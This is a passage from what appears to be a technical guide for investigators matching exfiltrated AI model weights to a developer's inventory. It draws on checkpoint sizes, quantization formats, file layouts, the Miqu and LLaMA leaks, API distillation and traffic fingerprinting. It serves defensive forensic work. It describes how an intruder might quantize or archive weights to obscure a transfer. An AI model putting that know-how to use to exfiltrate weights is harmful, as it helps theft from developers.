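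Some training software saves an extra set of weights, a moving average of the parameters over many recent steps. Averaging reduces the noise from individual steps, and the averaged model often performs better than the latest weights. DeepSeek kept a moving average while training DeepSeek-V3 to estimate how the model would perform later in the run. A 32-bit moving average adds 4 bytes per parameter, so a checkpoint that takes 12 bytes per parameter grows to 16, or 6.49 TB for the 405B model.

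A moving-average copy of the weights is a complete, working model. At the same precision, it is the same size as the latest weights, but its values and hashes differ. An investigator who compares a recovered file only with the latest weights could wrongly conclude that the file came from somewhere else, so the inventory should list the averaged weights separately.

Software can also save only some of the layers. Sun and colleagues tested a scheme that saves half of the layers at one checkpoint and the other half at the next. For Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the total storage for a whole run from 1,799.52 GB to 899.76 GB, or about 7 bytes per parameter for each save. One such checkpoint is not a complete model, so a thief would need both halves. When the researchers merged two consecutive halves and resumed training, the model ended with the same loss (its average prediction error) as the original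 run.

The entire folder is 1,799.52 GB, exactly 16 times the size of one checkpoint. Copying it would move about as much data as copying a single checkpoint of a 129-billion-parameter model stored at 14 bytes per parameter.

### Why investigators need the developer's recipe

Without the recipe, investigators can mistake a training checkpoint of one model for the plain weights of another. Tao and colleagues measured a checkpoint of 2,000.7 GB in decimal units. The plain weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2,000 GB at 16 bits per parameter. A 2 TB transfer could therefore contain the full training state of a medium-sized model or the plain weights of a model six times as large.

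Even an investigator who knows which model was copied can't reliably predict the size of its full checkpoint from its parameter count. The full checkpoint in *FlashNext-RL* is 923 GB and contains 32-bit parameters and all the optimizer state. That is 4.1 times the size of the exported 16-bit weights, which are about 225 GB, and a little over 8 bytes per exported parameter. An investigator who expected 14 bytes per parameter would look for a checkpoint of almost 1.6 TB and reject the real one.

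Muon or 16-bit moments would give about this ratio. So would ordinary Adam if part of the model were frozen, because parameters that training leaves unchanged need no moments. The model in the study does have frozen layers, so this explanation is plausible, but the two sizes alone cannot confirm it.

The best evidence is a surviving checkpoint from the same run. Investigators can divide its size by the number of parameters and use the result for the deleted ones, as long as the developer did not change the recipe in between. If none survives, they need the run's configuration and the version of the software that saved its checkpoints. These should show:

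- the optimizer for each group of tensors, and the precision of its moments
- whether the software saved master weights, a 16-bit copy or a moving average
- which parameters were frozen, and whether each save covered all the layers
- whether the software compressed the files

Each stage of training needs its own entry, since a developer may pretrain a model with Muon and then tune it with Adam. The two stages would leave training checkpoints of different sizes, even though the 16-bit weights from both would be the same size.

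## Recognizing quantized, distilled and adapter copies

A model with fewer bits per weight needs less memory and usually runs faster, so engineers often serve customers from quantized copies half or a quarter the size of the 16-bit weights. To match a transfer to such a copy, investigators need to know how many bits each weight takes up in the file, which is nearly always more than the format's name suggests.

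### Rounding in blocks

Four bits allow only 16 codes. In the 4-bit floating-point type common on current hardware, these stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Most weights in a language model are far smaller than 0.5, so plain rounding would turn nearly all of them into zero. Quantization software therefore rescales the weights before rounding, with a separate scale for each small block. A single scale for a whole tensor would have to fit the largest weight, and many of the others would still round to zero.

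Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues (2023), in *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification*, describe a standard way to do this, which seven companies including Microsoft, Meta and NVIDIA developed together. In their 4-bit format, MXFP4, the software:

1. splits the weights into blocks of 32
2. finds the largest absolute value in a block, rounds it down to a power of two and divides by 4 to get the block's scale
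3. divides every weight in the block by the scale and rounds the result to the nearest of the values above
4. stores the 32 codes and the scale.

Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.09. The largest power of two below it is 0.0625, and the scale is a quarter of that, 0.015625. Dividing the weights 0.09, −0.05, 0.03 and 0.002 by the scale gives 5.76, −3.2, 1.92 and 0.128, which round to 6, −3, 2 and 0. When the model runs, the software multiplies these by the scale and gets 0.09375, −0.046875, 0.03125 and 0, from which the original weights cannot be recovered.

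The scales take up space too. Each weight's share of its block gives the effective number of bits:

effective bits per weight = bits per value + bits per scale ÷ block size

MXFP4 has an 8-bit scale for each block of 32 weights, so it takes 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per weight. NVFP4, a format for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, has an 8-bit scale for every 16 weights, so it takes 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 bits. NVFP4 also has one 32-bit scale per tensor (NVIDIA, *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference*), which adds less than 5 kB for the 1,137 tensors of Llama 3.1 405B.

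Many smaller copies are in GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models on ordinary computers. Some GGUF quantization types have two layers of scales. According to *Explanation of the new k-quant methods*, a repost of the original description, Q4_K gives each block of 32 weights a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit minimum, and groups eight blocks together. Each weight takes 4 bits, the scale and minimum add 12/32 = 0.375 bits per weight, and two 16-bit numbers for each group of 256 weights add another 0.125, for a total of 4.5 bits per weight.

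| Format | Bits per value | Scales | Effective bits | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 16 | none | 16 | 811.7 GB |
| GGUF Q8_0 | 8 | 16 bits per 32 weights | 8.5 | 431.2 GB |
| MXFP8 or MXINT8 | 8 | 8 bits per 32 weights | 8.25 | 418.5 GB |
| FP8 in squares of 128 by 128 | 8 | 32 bits per 16,384 weights | 8.002 | 406.0 GB |
| MXFP6 | 6 | 8 bits per 32 weights | 6.25 | 317.1 GB |
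| GGUF Q5_K | 5 | as Q4_K | 5.5 | 279.0 GB |
| NVFP4 | 4 | 8 bits per 16 weights | 4.5 | 228.3 GB |
| GGUF Q4_K | 4 | 12 bits per 32 weights, 32 bits per 256 | 4.5 | 228.3 GB |
| MXFP4 | 4 | 8 bits per 32 weights | 4.25 | 215.6 GB |

The last column assumes that all 405.85 billion parameters are in the same format. "An 8-bit copy" is too imprecise for an inventory entry because 8-bit formats differ in size. The square-block version of FP8, which DeepSeek used to publish its V3 model, is 3% smaller than MXFP8. Taking a 4-bit copy to be a quarter of the 16-bit size is also too imprecise. For the 405B model, that gives 203 GB, which is 11% below its size in NVFP4.

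The formula works very well when all the large tensors have the same format. The documentation of llama.cpp's *quantize* tool lists measured averages for Llama 3.1 8B of 8.5008 bits per weight in Q8_0 and 16.0005 in the 16-bit version. The small excess over 8.5 and 16 bits comes from the normalization vectors, which contain 266,240 parameters. If the software stores these in 32 bits, the formula gives the same two averages.

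### Why real files are larger

Developers rarely round all of a model's tensors to the same number of bits. Some tensors affect the output more than others, so developers often keep the embedding table, the output matrix or the attention matrices at 16 bits. The Qwen developers' guide *llama.cpp* explains that such a mixture can greatly reduce the rounding error while only slightly raising the average number of bits.

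Leaving the embedding table and output matrix at 16 bits adds little to the size of a quantized copy of a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B. The two tensors take up 8.4 GB at that precision, and an MXFP4 copy grows from 215.6 to 221.8 GB, or by 3%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same two tensors hold 13% of the parameters, and leaving them at 16 bits makes an MXFP4 copy 36% larger. The attention matrices affect the size of a 405B copy much more. If a developer rounded only the model's feed-forward matrices to MXFP4 and left the rest at 16 bits, the copy would be 327 GB, which is larger than the whole model in a 6-bit format.

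GGUF labels such as Q4_K_M name a mix of quantization types. On Llama 3.1 8B, llama.cpp's developers measured an average of 4.89 bits per weight for Q4_K_M, compared with 4.5 for plain Q4_K. Users can also change the type of any tensor or delete whole layers. Removing one layer from Llama 3.1 405B would reduce the file by 1.8 GB at 4.5 bits per weight.

The documentation also lists a size of 249.1 GB for Llama 3.1 405B in Q4_K_M, or 4.91 bits per weight. This figure is probably an estimate, because the quantized size is 15.3% of the 32-bit size for all three listed models, from 8 to 405 billion parameters. That suggests someone measured one model and scaled the result up. Larger models tend to average fewer bits per weight in Q4_K_M, so a real file may well be a few gigabytes smaller.

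Some models are trained at a precision lower than 16 bits. Modal, a cloud computing company, describes DeepSeek-V4 as one of several leading open models trained natively in 4-bit floating point. A 4-bit file of such a model may contain the weights as training produced them, with no higher-precision version elsewhere.

### When a small copy looks like a smaller model

A 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 405B is about as large as a 16-bit copy of a model with 110 billion parameters (108 billion for MXFP4, 114 billion for NVFP4). The 16-bit weights of Llama 4 Scout take up about 218 GB. That is 1% more than Llama 3.1 405B in MXFP4, and 2% less than an MXFP4 copy that keeps the embedding table and output matrix at 16 bits. An investigator who knew only that roughly 220 GB had passed through a firewall could not tell which model had been copied.

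The difference matters to responders because a 4-bit copy can be nearly as capable as the original. NVIDIA reports that DeepSeek-R1-0528 lost 1% or less on key language tasks when NVIDIA converted the model from 8 bits to the 4-bit NVFP4 format. NVIDIA sells the chips that run this format, so it has an interest in the result, but developers would be unlikely to serve customers from 4-bit copies if the loss were large.

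Other traces can separate the two models:

- The storage log may name the files or the account that read them. An account for the serving machines may have access to the quantized copy and not to the 16-bit weights.
- Investigators may recover a file header. Quantized files in safetensors format usually have extra tensors for the scales, and a matrix 53,248 numbers wide belongs to the 405B model whatever its precision.
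- The quantized copy has its own existence window, which starts when an engineer made it and not when training produced the checkpoint.

### The Miqu leak

In January 2024, quantized files of an unreleased model by the French company Mistral appeared on the internet. On or about January 28, according to VentureBeat, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. The same day, someone posted a link to it on the anonymous message board 4chan. In *miqu-1-70b*, miqudev first uploaded a single GGUF file of 25.5 GB. Two more followed, and the miqudev repository then held three versions of the same model:

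| File type | Size | Effective bits in Miqu | Effective bits in Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2_K | 25.5 GB | 2.96 | 3.16 |
| Q4_K_M | 41.4 GB | 4.80 | 4.89 |
| Q5_K_M | 48.8 GB | 5.66 | 5.70 |

The third column divides each file's size by 68.98 billion, the parameter count of Llama 2 70B, which Miqu turned out to be based on. The fourth column shows llama.cpp's measurements. The averages for the same label differ by up to 6%, partly because the embedding table and output matrix make up less than 1% of the larger model. At Miqu's average of 4.80 bits per parameter, a Q4_K_M copy of Llama 3.1 405B would be 243.5 GB instead of 249.1 GB.

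Outsiders guessed the model's origin from indirect clues. Its page gave a prompt format, the required layout for user requests, that matched Mistral's. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, asked whether "miqu" stood for "MIstral QUantized". The model also did unusually well on benchmarks, coming close to GPT-4 on one. It equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open model, in most of the early tests described in The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Some people suspected that Mistral had leaked the model deliberately, since the company had released models without announcement before.

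The clues suggested the right company but could not have identified a checkpoint. Anyone can tune a model to use Mistral's prompt format, and a high score shows only that a model is good.

A few days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the files came from his company. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" for leaking a quantized and watermarked version of an old model. (A watermark is a hidden mark that lets the developer recognize its own model.) Mensch said that Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2 and finished pretraining on the day it released Mistral 7B, September 27, 2023. The model was therefore four months old when it leaked. Mensch proposed an edit to the files' Hugging Face page, with the comment "Might consider attribution", rather than asking Hugging Face to remove them. The edit was accepted.

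His statement identifies the model, its approximate date, its representation and the kind of place it leaked from, which is much of what investigators usually want to know. It does not explain how Mistral worked this out or whether the watermark helped. Mistral's own network logs may have been of little use, because the files leaked from a customer. At most, the logs would have shown an earlier authorized delivery to that customer.

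It is also unclear how many of the three files the customer had. In *Might consider attribution*, the Hugging Face discussion of Mensch's edit, one user claimed that Mistral had given some partners a quantized version and that the smaller files might be further reductions of it. Nobody confirmed this, but llama.cpp has an option to requantize a quantized file, with a warning that this can severely reduce quality. If the user was right, only the 48.8 GB file, out of the repository's 115.7 GB, was copied from the customer.

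Another user, 152334H, soon published *miqu-1-70b-sf*, a version "dequantised from q5 to f16", meaning converted from the 5-bit file back into 16-bit numbers. Labonne, who was still unsure about the model's origin, recommended it as "a good unquantized version". That description was misleading because the conversion stored the rounded values in a larger format without restoring the lost precision. A hosting company's page for the converted model, also titled *miqu-1-70b-sf*, lists 69 billion parameters, which take up 138 GB at 16 bits, 2.8 times the size of the 5-bit file.

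The converted files took up 138 GB, as Mistral's own 16-bit weights would. An investigator who found only those files could easily have concluded that someone had stolen the original, then searched the logs for a 138 GB transfer that never happened. Checking the weight values would have prevented this mistake, because they still fell on the coarse steps of the 5-bit format.

Some later versions were even larger. wolfram published *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, a model with 103 billion parameters, and named 152334H's conversion as its base. axra published *miqu-120b*, a 16-bit model with 120 billion parameters (240 GB), without a description, though its name suggests the same origin. A model that appears after a theft can therefore be almost five times as large as the largest file in the original leak. The size of a public file is poor evidence of how much data was taken, or of which machine or customer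 it came from.

### Distilled models

In distillation, as Just Security describes it, a "student" model learns to replicate the behaviour of a "teacher". The student has its own architecture, so the teacher's size doesn't indicate the student's. DeepSeek's R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters. In January 2025, DeepSeek released several smaller models that it had trained on R1's answers. The largest uses the architecture and starting weights of Llama 3.3 70B. Its 16-bit weights take up 141.1 GB, exactly as much as those of the five 70-billion-parameter text models in Meta's Llama 3 series, so an investigator going by size could confuse it with any of those models but not with R1.

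A stolen distilled model matches only its own entry in the inventory. If an inventory lists a large model and its 16-bit and 4-bit copies but omits a small student made for a cheaper service, investigators cannot identify the student by any calculation from the large model. The student's own checkpoints, training state and quantized copies each need an entry too. Recording which checkpoint served as the teacher helps responders work out which abilities the student may have learned.

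### Distillation through an API

An outsider can also distil a model without breaking into anything, by sending many questions through its API, the interface that paying customers use, and training another model on the answers. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this since at least late 2024. The agencies put the scale at billions of tokens over millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

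A distillation campaign doesn't copy a checkpoint, so there is no file to match. Ten billion tokens of English text would take up about 40 GB, close to the size of Miqu's 4-bit file, but the text would leave in millions of ordinary answers over weeks or months. According to the advisory, the companies spread their requests across the developers' own APIs, cloud providers and resellers, and hid their location behind grey-market proxies known as "transfer stations".

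The evidence is in account and usage records. The agencies advise developers to look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, subscriptions with the throughput of a large business, and unusual ratios of usage to subscriptions. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists other signs from the advisory, such as round-the-clock use without human pauses and coordinated behaviour across groups of accounts.

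The model involved is usually easier to identify after distillation through an API than after a theft of files, because each API request names the model that should answer it. The reported dates can still conflict with the models named. The advisory says that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, so either the period or the list must be wrong.

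A developer that finds a competitor's model suspiciously similar to its own should check its API records before assuming that someone stole the weights. The remedies also differ. The agencies recommend countering API distillation by subtly changing the answers sent to suspected accounts, which would do nothing against someone who already has the weights.

### Adapters

An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes how an existing model behaves. Developers use adapters because tuning every parameter of a large model is expensive. In the most common method, called LoRA, the training software freezes the original matrices and learns a correction for each chosen matrix W, as the product of two thin matrices B and A:

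adapted matrix = W + s × B × A

The number s is a fixed scaling factor. If W has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The rank r is usually between 8 and 64. The correction has r × (m + n) parameters instead of m × n. For a query matrix of Llama 3.1 405B, a correction of rank 16 has 524,288 parameters instead of 268 million.

| Matrices with an adapter | Rank | Parameters | Size at 16 bits |
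|---|---|---|---|
| Query and value | 16 | 101 million | 0.20 GB |
| All seven in each layer | 16 | 623 million | 1.25 GB |
| All seven in each layer | 64 | 2,494 million | 4.99 GB |

Even the largest of these is 0.6% the size of the base model's weights, small enough to go unnoticed in a busy network's daily traffic. An adapter's training state is also small. At 12 bytes per parameter, it would take up 7.5 GB for the 1.25 GB adapter.

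An adapter is useless without its base model because it contains only corrections to that model's weights. They cannot be added to a model with different dimensions, and adding them to an unrelated model of the same shape would produce mostly noise. A thief who takes an adapter for a secret base model gains little unless they also have the base or get it later. If the base is open-weight, the thief can download it to get the complete tuned model. Investigators who identify a stolen adapter should find out where its base came from and, if the base is not public, check older transfers for it.

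A recovered adapter is easy to match to its base architecture because its matrix dimensions must fit those of the base, and its tensor names usually include layer numbers. The shapes alone do not show which checkpoint of the base the developer used. Hugging Face's adapter software also saves a configuration file with the name or path of the base model, which may lead to an entry in the inventory.

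Engineers can also merge an adapter into its base by calculating W + s × B × A once and saving the result. The merged checkpoint has the same tensor shapes as the base and, at the same precision, the same size. A developer that has tuned one base for twenty customers may therefore hold either one large copy and twenty small files, or twenty full-sized copies that investigators can't tell apart by size.

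### Copies that an intruder made

An intruder with access to the 16-bit weights may quantize them on the developer's own machines before sending them out. The inventory then has no entry for the quantized copy, and the number of bytes sent may match nothing in the inventory or, worse, match a smaller model that wasn't stolen.

Investigators can allow for this by calculating how large each listed checkpoint would be in the common formats. They can also estimate the parameter count from the size of the transfer. A 230 GB file could hold 115 billion parameters at 16 bits, 223 billion in MXFP8 or 409 billion in NVFP4. The last figure is within 1% of Llama 3.1 405B's parameter count, so a developer with that model in storage would have to consider it even if its staff had never made a 4-bit copy. These calculations cover only standard formats, and the smallest type in llama.cpp's table averages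 about 2 bits per weight. Researchers have shown that lossy copies can be far smaller, so a small transfer does not rule out a large model.

Making the reduced copy leaves traces. The software has to read the whole original, so a storage log might show one account reading 812 GB shortly before 230 GB left the network. The conversion also takes disk space. llama.cpp's documentation describes a method that converts the original to a 16-bit GGUF file, then quantizes that file. Keeping all three versions of the 405B model on one disk would take almost 1.9 TB. A sudden rise in disk use on a machine that normally holds no models would be worth investigating, as would a long job that nobody scheduled.

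If the intruder quantized the checkpoint, the copy's hashes will not be in any of the developer's manifests, but investigators who recover part of the copy can still compare its rounded values with the weights of each candidate. The original only had to exist while the intruder was reading it, and the quantized copy may have been stored on a staging machine for days before it was sent out. If the developer deleted the original during those days, an investigator who compares existence windows only with the time of the outgoing transfer could rule out the right checkpoint.

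## Reading file counts and layouts

The 812 GB of weights in Llama 3.1 405B can be stored as 8 files, 191 files or many thousands, depending on the software that wrote them. If transfer records show individual files, the number, names and sizes of those files can point to the system that wrote the copy. They can also help distinguish models with the same total size in bytes.

### Who decides how a checkpoint is split

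A large model trains on hundreds or thousands of GPUs, each run by a process called a worker. Engineers divide the job in several ways at once. Tensor parallelism splits each matrix across GPUs, pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different GPUs, and data parallelism runs several copies of the model on different training examples. Gathering all the pieces for every save would delay training, so workers usually write their own pieces, and the number of files depends on the number of workers.

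Serving needs far fewer GPUs than training, often the eight in a single machine. Some developers split the weights in advance into one file per GPU. Publishing tools split them by size, regardless of GPU count, adding tensors to each file until the next tensor would push it over a maximum size.

Serving software doesn't always need its own file layout. AWS's *Checkpoint Loading Framework Capability* describes a loader in which each worker reads only its portion of each tensor from disk, so a serving machine can load a publishing tool's files directly.

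### File names and what they suggest

The table shows typical names for a checkpoint at step 80,000. Versions and settings change the details.

| Software | Typical names | What sets the number of files | Likely place |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch Distributed Checkpoint | `__0_0.distcp`, `__1_0.distcp`, `.metadata` | Number of workers | Training storage |
| DeepSpeed | `global_step80000/`, with files ending in `_model_states.pt` and `_optim_states.pt` | Number of workers, for the optimizer files | Training storage |
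| Megatron-LM, older format | `iter_0080000/mp_rank_00_000/model_optim_rng.pt` | Tensor pieces × pipeline stages | Training storage |
| Meta's own format | `consolidated.00.pth` | Number of GPUs that will run the model | Release or serving storage |
| safetensors, as Hugging Face's tools write it | `model-00001-of-00191.safetensors` | Maximum file size | Release, evaluation or serving storage |

In the names of PyTorch's `.distcp` files, the first number identifies the worker. The two numbers in Megatron's `mp_rank_00_000` identify the tensor piece and the pipeline stage, so a model cut into 8 tensor pieces and 16 stages has 128 such folders. Newer versions of Megatron can also write `.distcp` files, so that ending is weak evidence of which framework trained the model.

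DeepSpeed and Megatron include the step number in folder names, so investigators can identify the exact checkpoint from a storage log that shows the full path. Safetensors file names have no step number but include the total number of files, so investigators who recover a single name know how many files to look for.

DeepSpeed checkpoints also have a recognizable mix of file sizes. According to Sun and colleagues, each GPU writes only its own piece of the optimizer state, while the weights usually go into one combined, ready-to-run file. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on eight GPUs, so each of their 112 GB checkpoints should contain eight optimizer files of about 12 GB each, plus 16 GB of weights.

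File names and layouts are only clues to where a copy was held, because engineers convert files between formats. An evaluation team may also keep a training checkpoint as the training system wrote it, and a training team may start a new run from safetensors files.

### Layouts at ByteDance

*ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes how ByteDance saves checkpoints on a platform with tens of thousands of GPUs. Each worker writes a model file, an optimizer file and an extra-state file for data such as the random number generator's state. Some workers also save their position in the training data. One metadata file for the whole checkpoint records which part of which tensor is in each file.

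ByteDance has used the system to train a 405-billion-parameter model on 8,960 GPUs. At three files per worker, one checkpoint would have 26,880 files, not counting the metadata and training-data files. If the model had the same number of parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, the model files would average about 91 MB and the optimizer files about 544 MB. A transfer of 8,960 files of roughly 91 MB each would suggest that an intruder had copied only the weights from training storage.

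The files should be fairly similar in size, because the software gives each piece of a tensor to the worker with the least to write so far. Other systems have the first data-parallel group save all the weights, so the size of a worker's files depends on its group.

The division of work stays the same throughout a training session but can change when the run restarts, for example because engineers have removed faulty machines. This can help investigators narrow down which checkpoint was copied. If a run used 8,960 workers up to step 40,000 and 8,704 after that, a copy with 8,704 optimizer files must come from the later part.

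Resharding, which means rearranging a checkpoint for a different number of GPUs, is very common. Over six months, ByteDance counted 1,870 cases when pretraining resumed, 13,080 when a model moved to another stage of training and 19,844 for evaluations. Its engineers used to reshard with scripts that downloaded a checkpoint, rearranged it and uploaded the result, leaving another copy of the same weights in a different number of files. ByteCheckpoint instead rearranges the data as it loads, so it needs no new files. An investigator who finds an unfamiliar file count should ask whether the developer still uses such scripts before concluding that the checkpoint is missing from the inventory.

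On ByteDance's platform, the training framework was a clue to the type of model. Teams typically used Megatron-LM for large language models, with an average of 301 GPUs per job, and preferred PyTorch's FSDP for speech and video models, with an average of 25. A path in a log may not reveal which machines held the file, because ByteDance moves older checkpoints from fast drives to slower ones but keeps the original paths.

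### The LLaMA leak of 2023

Meta's first LLaMA models show how much a file count can reveal. Meta offered the four models to researchers on February 24, 2023. A week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a 4chan user posted a BitTorrent link to the entire package. Vice called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model and reported that Meta did not deny it.

In early March, *llama-dl*, by a developer called shawwn, listed the files with their exact sizes. He had downloaded them from Meta's servers and found that BitTorrent software accepted them as identical to the leaked ones.

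| Model | Weight files | Bytes in each file | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1 | 13,476,939,516 | 13.48 GB |
| 13B | 2 | 13,016,334,699 | 26.03 GB |
| 30B | 4 | 16,265,763,099 | 65.06 GB |
| 65B | 8 | 16,323,959,449 | 130.59 GB |

Meta's instructions for running the models, *LLaMA*, list the same numbers, 1, 2, 4 and 8, for the GPU processes the models need. Each file held one GPU's share of the weights. Within this family, the number of weight files was enough to identify the model.

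The size of a single file was much less helpful. Files from the 30B and 65B models differ in size by only 0.4%, because Meta divided the larger model among twice as many GPUs. An investigator who saw one 16.3 GB file in a rough network log could not have told which of the two models it came from.

The byte total could also have been misleading. The complete leak was 235 GB, about the size of a single 118-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, but the file list shows that it contained four smaller models.

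Splitting a model for several GPUs also slightly increases the total size of its files. The 65B files are 20.4 MB larger than expected from the architecture. About 18.5 MB of this is probably seven extra copies of the normalization vectors, because each GPU needs a full set. This explanation is inferred from the file sizes, but the 30B files have a similar excess.

The size of a model's checklist file also shows how many weight files the model has. Each model came with a checklist of 100, 154, 262 or 478 bytes. Every additional weight file adds 54 bytes, which is the length of a 32-character hash, two spaces, the file name and a line break. If a file listing had left out the weights, the 478-byte checklist would still have shown that there were eight of them.

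File counts and layouts don't identify which recipient leaked the files. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, describes a June 2023 letter in which the two US senators wrote that the full model had appeared online within days of its release to approved researchers. All those researchers would have received the same weights in the same layout. But the torrent contained a download link that, according to shawwn, Meta had issued to the leaker personally. If he was right, Meta could have looked up the recipient in its own records without comparing any weight files.

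### When several models have the same count

File counts became less distinctive as Meta released more models. Meta's model list shows eight files for each 70B model, the 90B vision models and two versions of Llama 3.1 405B, one at 16 bits and one at 8. Investigators would have to use file sizes as well. At 16 bits, each of the eight files is about 17.6 GB for a 70B text model and 101.5 GB for the 405B model.

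The 405B model also has a 16-bit version with duplicate key-value heads, stored in 16 files of about 51 GB each. Meta's *Download Llama* explains that this version needs at least two machines with eight GPUs each. The eight-file version can run on one such machine because the software reduces its weights to 8 bits as it runs. A transfer of sixteen 51 GB files would therefore suggest a copy prepared for two machines, although it could have been in a release bucket and never used for serving.

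Published file counts may be wrong, so investigators should count the actual files wherever a copy survives. Meta's list gives one file for Llama 2 13B, but Mintlify's guide says the model runs across two GPUs, as the first LLaMA 13B did, which suggests two files.

Layouts can also be nested. On July 23, 2024, marcsun13 proposed adding the 405B weights to Hugging Face in eight folders, `consolidated.00` to `consolidated.07`, each containing 22 safetensors files (*Update original/mp16/README.md*, 2024). Each folder holds one GPU's share of the weights, split further to keep the files small. An investigator who recorded only "176 files" would miss that the weights had first been divided among eight GPUs for serving.

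### Why the sizes repeat in Llama 3.1 405B

An ordered list of file sizes can contain much more information than a count or a total. For example, Meta's listing for Llama 3.1 405B has two files of 4.81 and 4.03 GB, followed by a repeating sequence of 4.63, 4.63 and 3.49 GB.

The pattern comes from packing tensors in order into files of at most 5 GB. In each layer, the attention matrices come first: query and output at 0.54 GB each, key and value at 0.03 GB each. Three feed-forward matrices of 1.74 GB each follow. The software does not cut a tensor in two, so if the next one doesn't fit, it starts a new file:

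| File | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Embedding table; query, key and value matrices of layer 1 | 4.81 GB |
| 2 | Output matrix and first two feed-forward matrices of layer 1 | 4.03 GB |
| 3 | Last feed-forward matrix of layer 1; attention and first feed-forward matrix of layer 2 | 4.63 GB |
| 4 | Last two feed-forward matrices of layer 2; attention of layer 3 | 4.63 GB |
| 5 | First two feed-forward matrices of layer 3 | 3.49 GB |
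| 6 | Last feed-forward matrix of layer 3; attention and first feed-forward matrix of layer 4 | 4.63 GB |

File 6 begins at the same point in layer 3 as file 3 did in layer 1, so the cycle repeats. Continuing the calculation through all 126 layers gives 191 files. Of these, 125 are 4.63 GB, 63 are 3.49 GB, and the other three each have a unique size.

Investigators can also infer the architecture from the file sizes. One feed-forward matrix is half of 3.49 GB, and a layer's attention matrices together take up the difference between 4.63 and 3.49 GB. In the version with duplicate key-value heads, the same packing would give 4.70, 4.70 and 3.49 GB, so the size of a single file could distinguish the two versions. Another model with nearly the same total size as Llama 3.1 405B would be unlikely to produce this cycle of file sizes unless its layers had the same dimensions.

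A different maximum file size produces a different list of sizes. When huggyllama republished LLaMA 65B, its eight leaked files became 14 safetensors files. The seventh is 9.71 GB, exactly the size of six layers, which fits a maximum of 10 GB. With that limit, nearly all the files would be 9.71 GB, so investigators would learn less from their order. Investigators who calculate expected layouts should therefore try several common limits for each candidate.

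Some file splits reflect upload limits rather than the model's structure. Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B* is a quantized model in a single program file, which Mozilla had to split because Hugging Face limited uploads to 50 GB. Users rejoin the parts after downloading them.

File sizes can help show how a checkpoint was split. Cutting a file mechanically usually produces equal parts and a smaller remainder, whereas files written for a group of GPUs are often all the same size. Packing whole tensors into files up to a size limit tends to produce uneven sizes below that limit, though the LLaMA 65B example shows that it can also produce long runs of equal files.

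### When file boundaries survive

Storage logs preserve file boundaries best. If a download tool fetches each file with a single request, the log has one entry per file, with its name and the number of bytes sent. But many tools fetch large files in parts, several at a time. A tool that requests 8 MiB at a time would make 553 requests for one 4.63 GB file. Investigators can still group the requests by file name and add up the bytes sent, but they should use the file's full size if the log includes it, because failed and repeated requests inflate the total.

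Reading a file in parts is not suspicious in itself, because it can make reading faster. When Wan and colleagues had several threads read different parts of the same file, the speed rose from 400 MB per second to between 2 and 3 GB per second.

Network records are less dependable. The log may show each file's size if the tool opens a new connection for every file, but only a total if it reuses one connection. A full packet capture could still show a short pause and a new request before each file, even if the traffic is encrypted. When several files share a connection at the same time, their packets mix and the boundaries between them may be impossible to recover.

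Where file boundaries survive, network overhead matters less than it does when only the total size is known. It adds a similar percentage to every file, so a 4.63 GB shard still looks about 1.33 times as large as a 3.49 GB one. Investigators can compare these ratios before they know the exact overhead.

An intruder can remove the file boundaries by packing the files into an archive. If they then split the archive, the new parts reflect their tool's settings, as with the five parts of the encrypted archive in the July 2026 incident. The storage log from when the intruder read the files may still show the original layout, so investigators should compare candidate checkpoints with these internal reads as well as with the traffic that left the network.

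### Evidence from encrypted films

The closest tested example of this kind of matching is *Identifying HTTPS-Protected Netflix Videos in Real-Time* (2017), in which Andrew Reed and Michael Kranch showed that an observer could recognize Netflix films without decrypting them. Netflix sends each film in short segments, and busy scenes need more data than still ones, so each film produces a distinctive sequence of segment sizes that encryption does not hide.

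Reed and Kranch built a database of fingerprints for 42,027 videos. Their software estimated the segment sizes from TCP/IP headers, the unencrypted delivery information in each packet, and looked for a matching sequence. They reported that the fingerprints could distinguish videos with more than 99.99% accuracy. In a test on 200 random 20-minute streams, the system identified 99.5%, most of them in under two and a half minutes.

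This is strong evidence that sizes alone can identify encrypted content in a large, known library. But the accuracy figures do not apply to checkpoints, because Netflix's player requested segments in a predictable way, while an intruder can choose the download tool, change the order of the files or put them all in one archive. Many checkpoint files also share the same few sizes, so a short run of them provides less information than the same number of film segments.

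The largest difference between identifying a film and identifying a checkpoint is how much the candidates vary in size. Two films have different segment sizes because their scenes differ, but if a training run saved 100 checkpoints in the same layout, a perfect match on file sizes would fit all 100 equally well.

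## What hashes and recovered fragments can prove

Checkpoints of the same size still differ in content, so investigators who recover even part of a stolen copy can compare it with each candidate.

### What a match or a mismatch means

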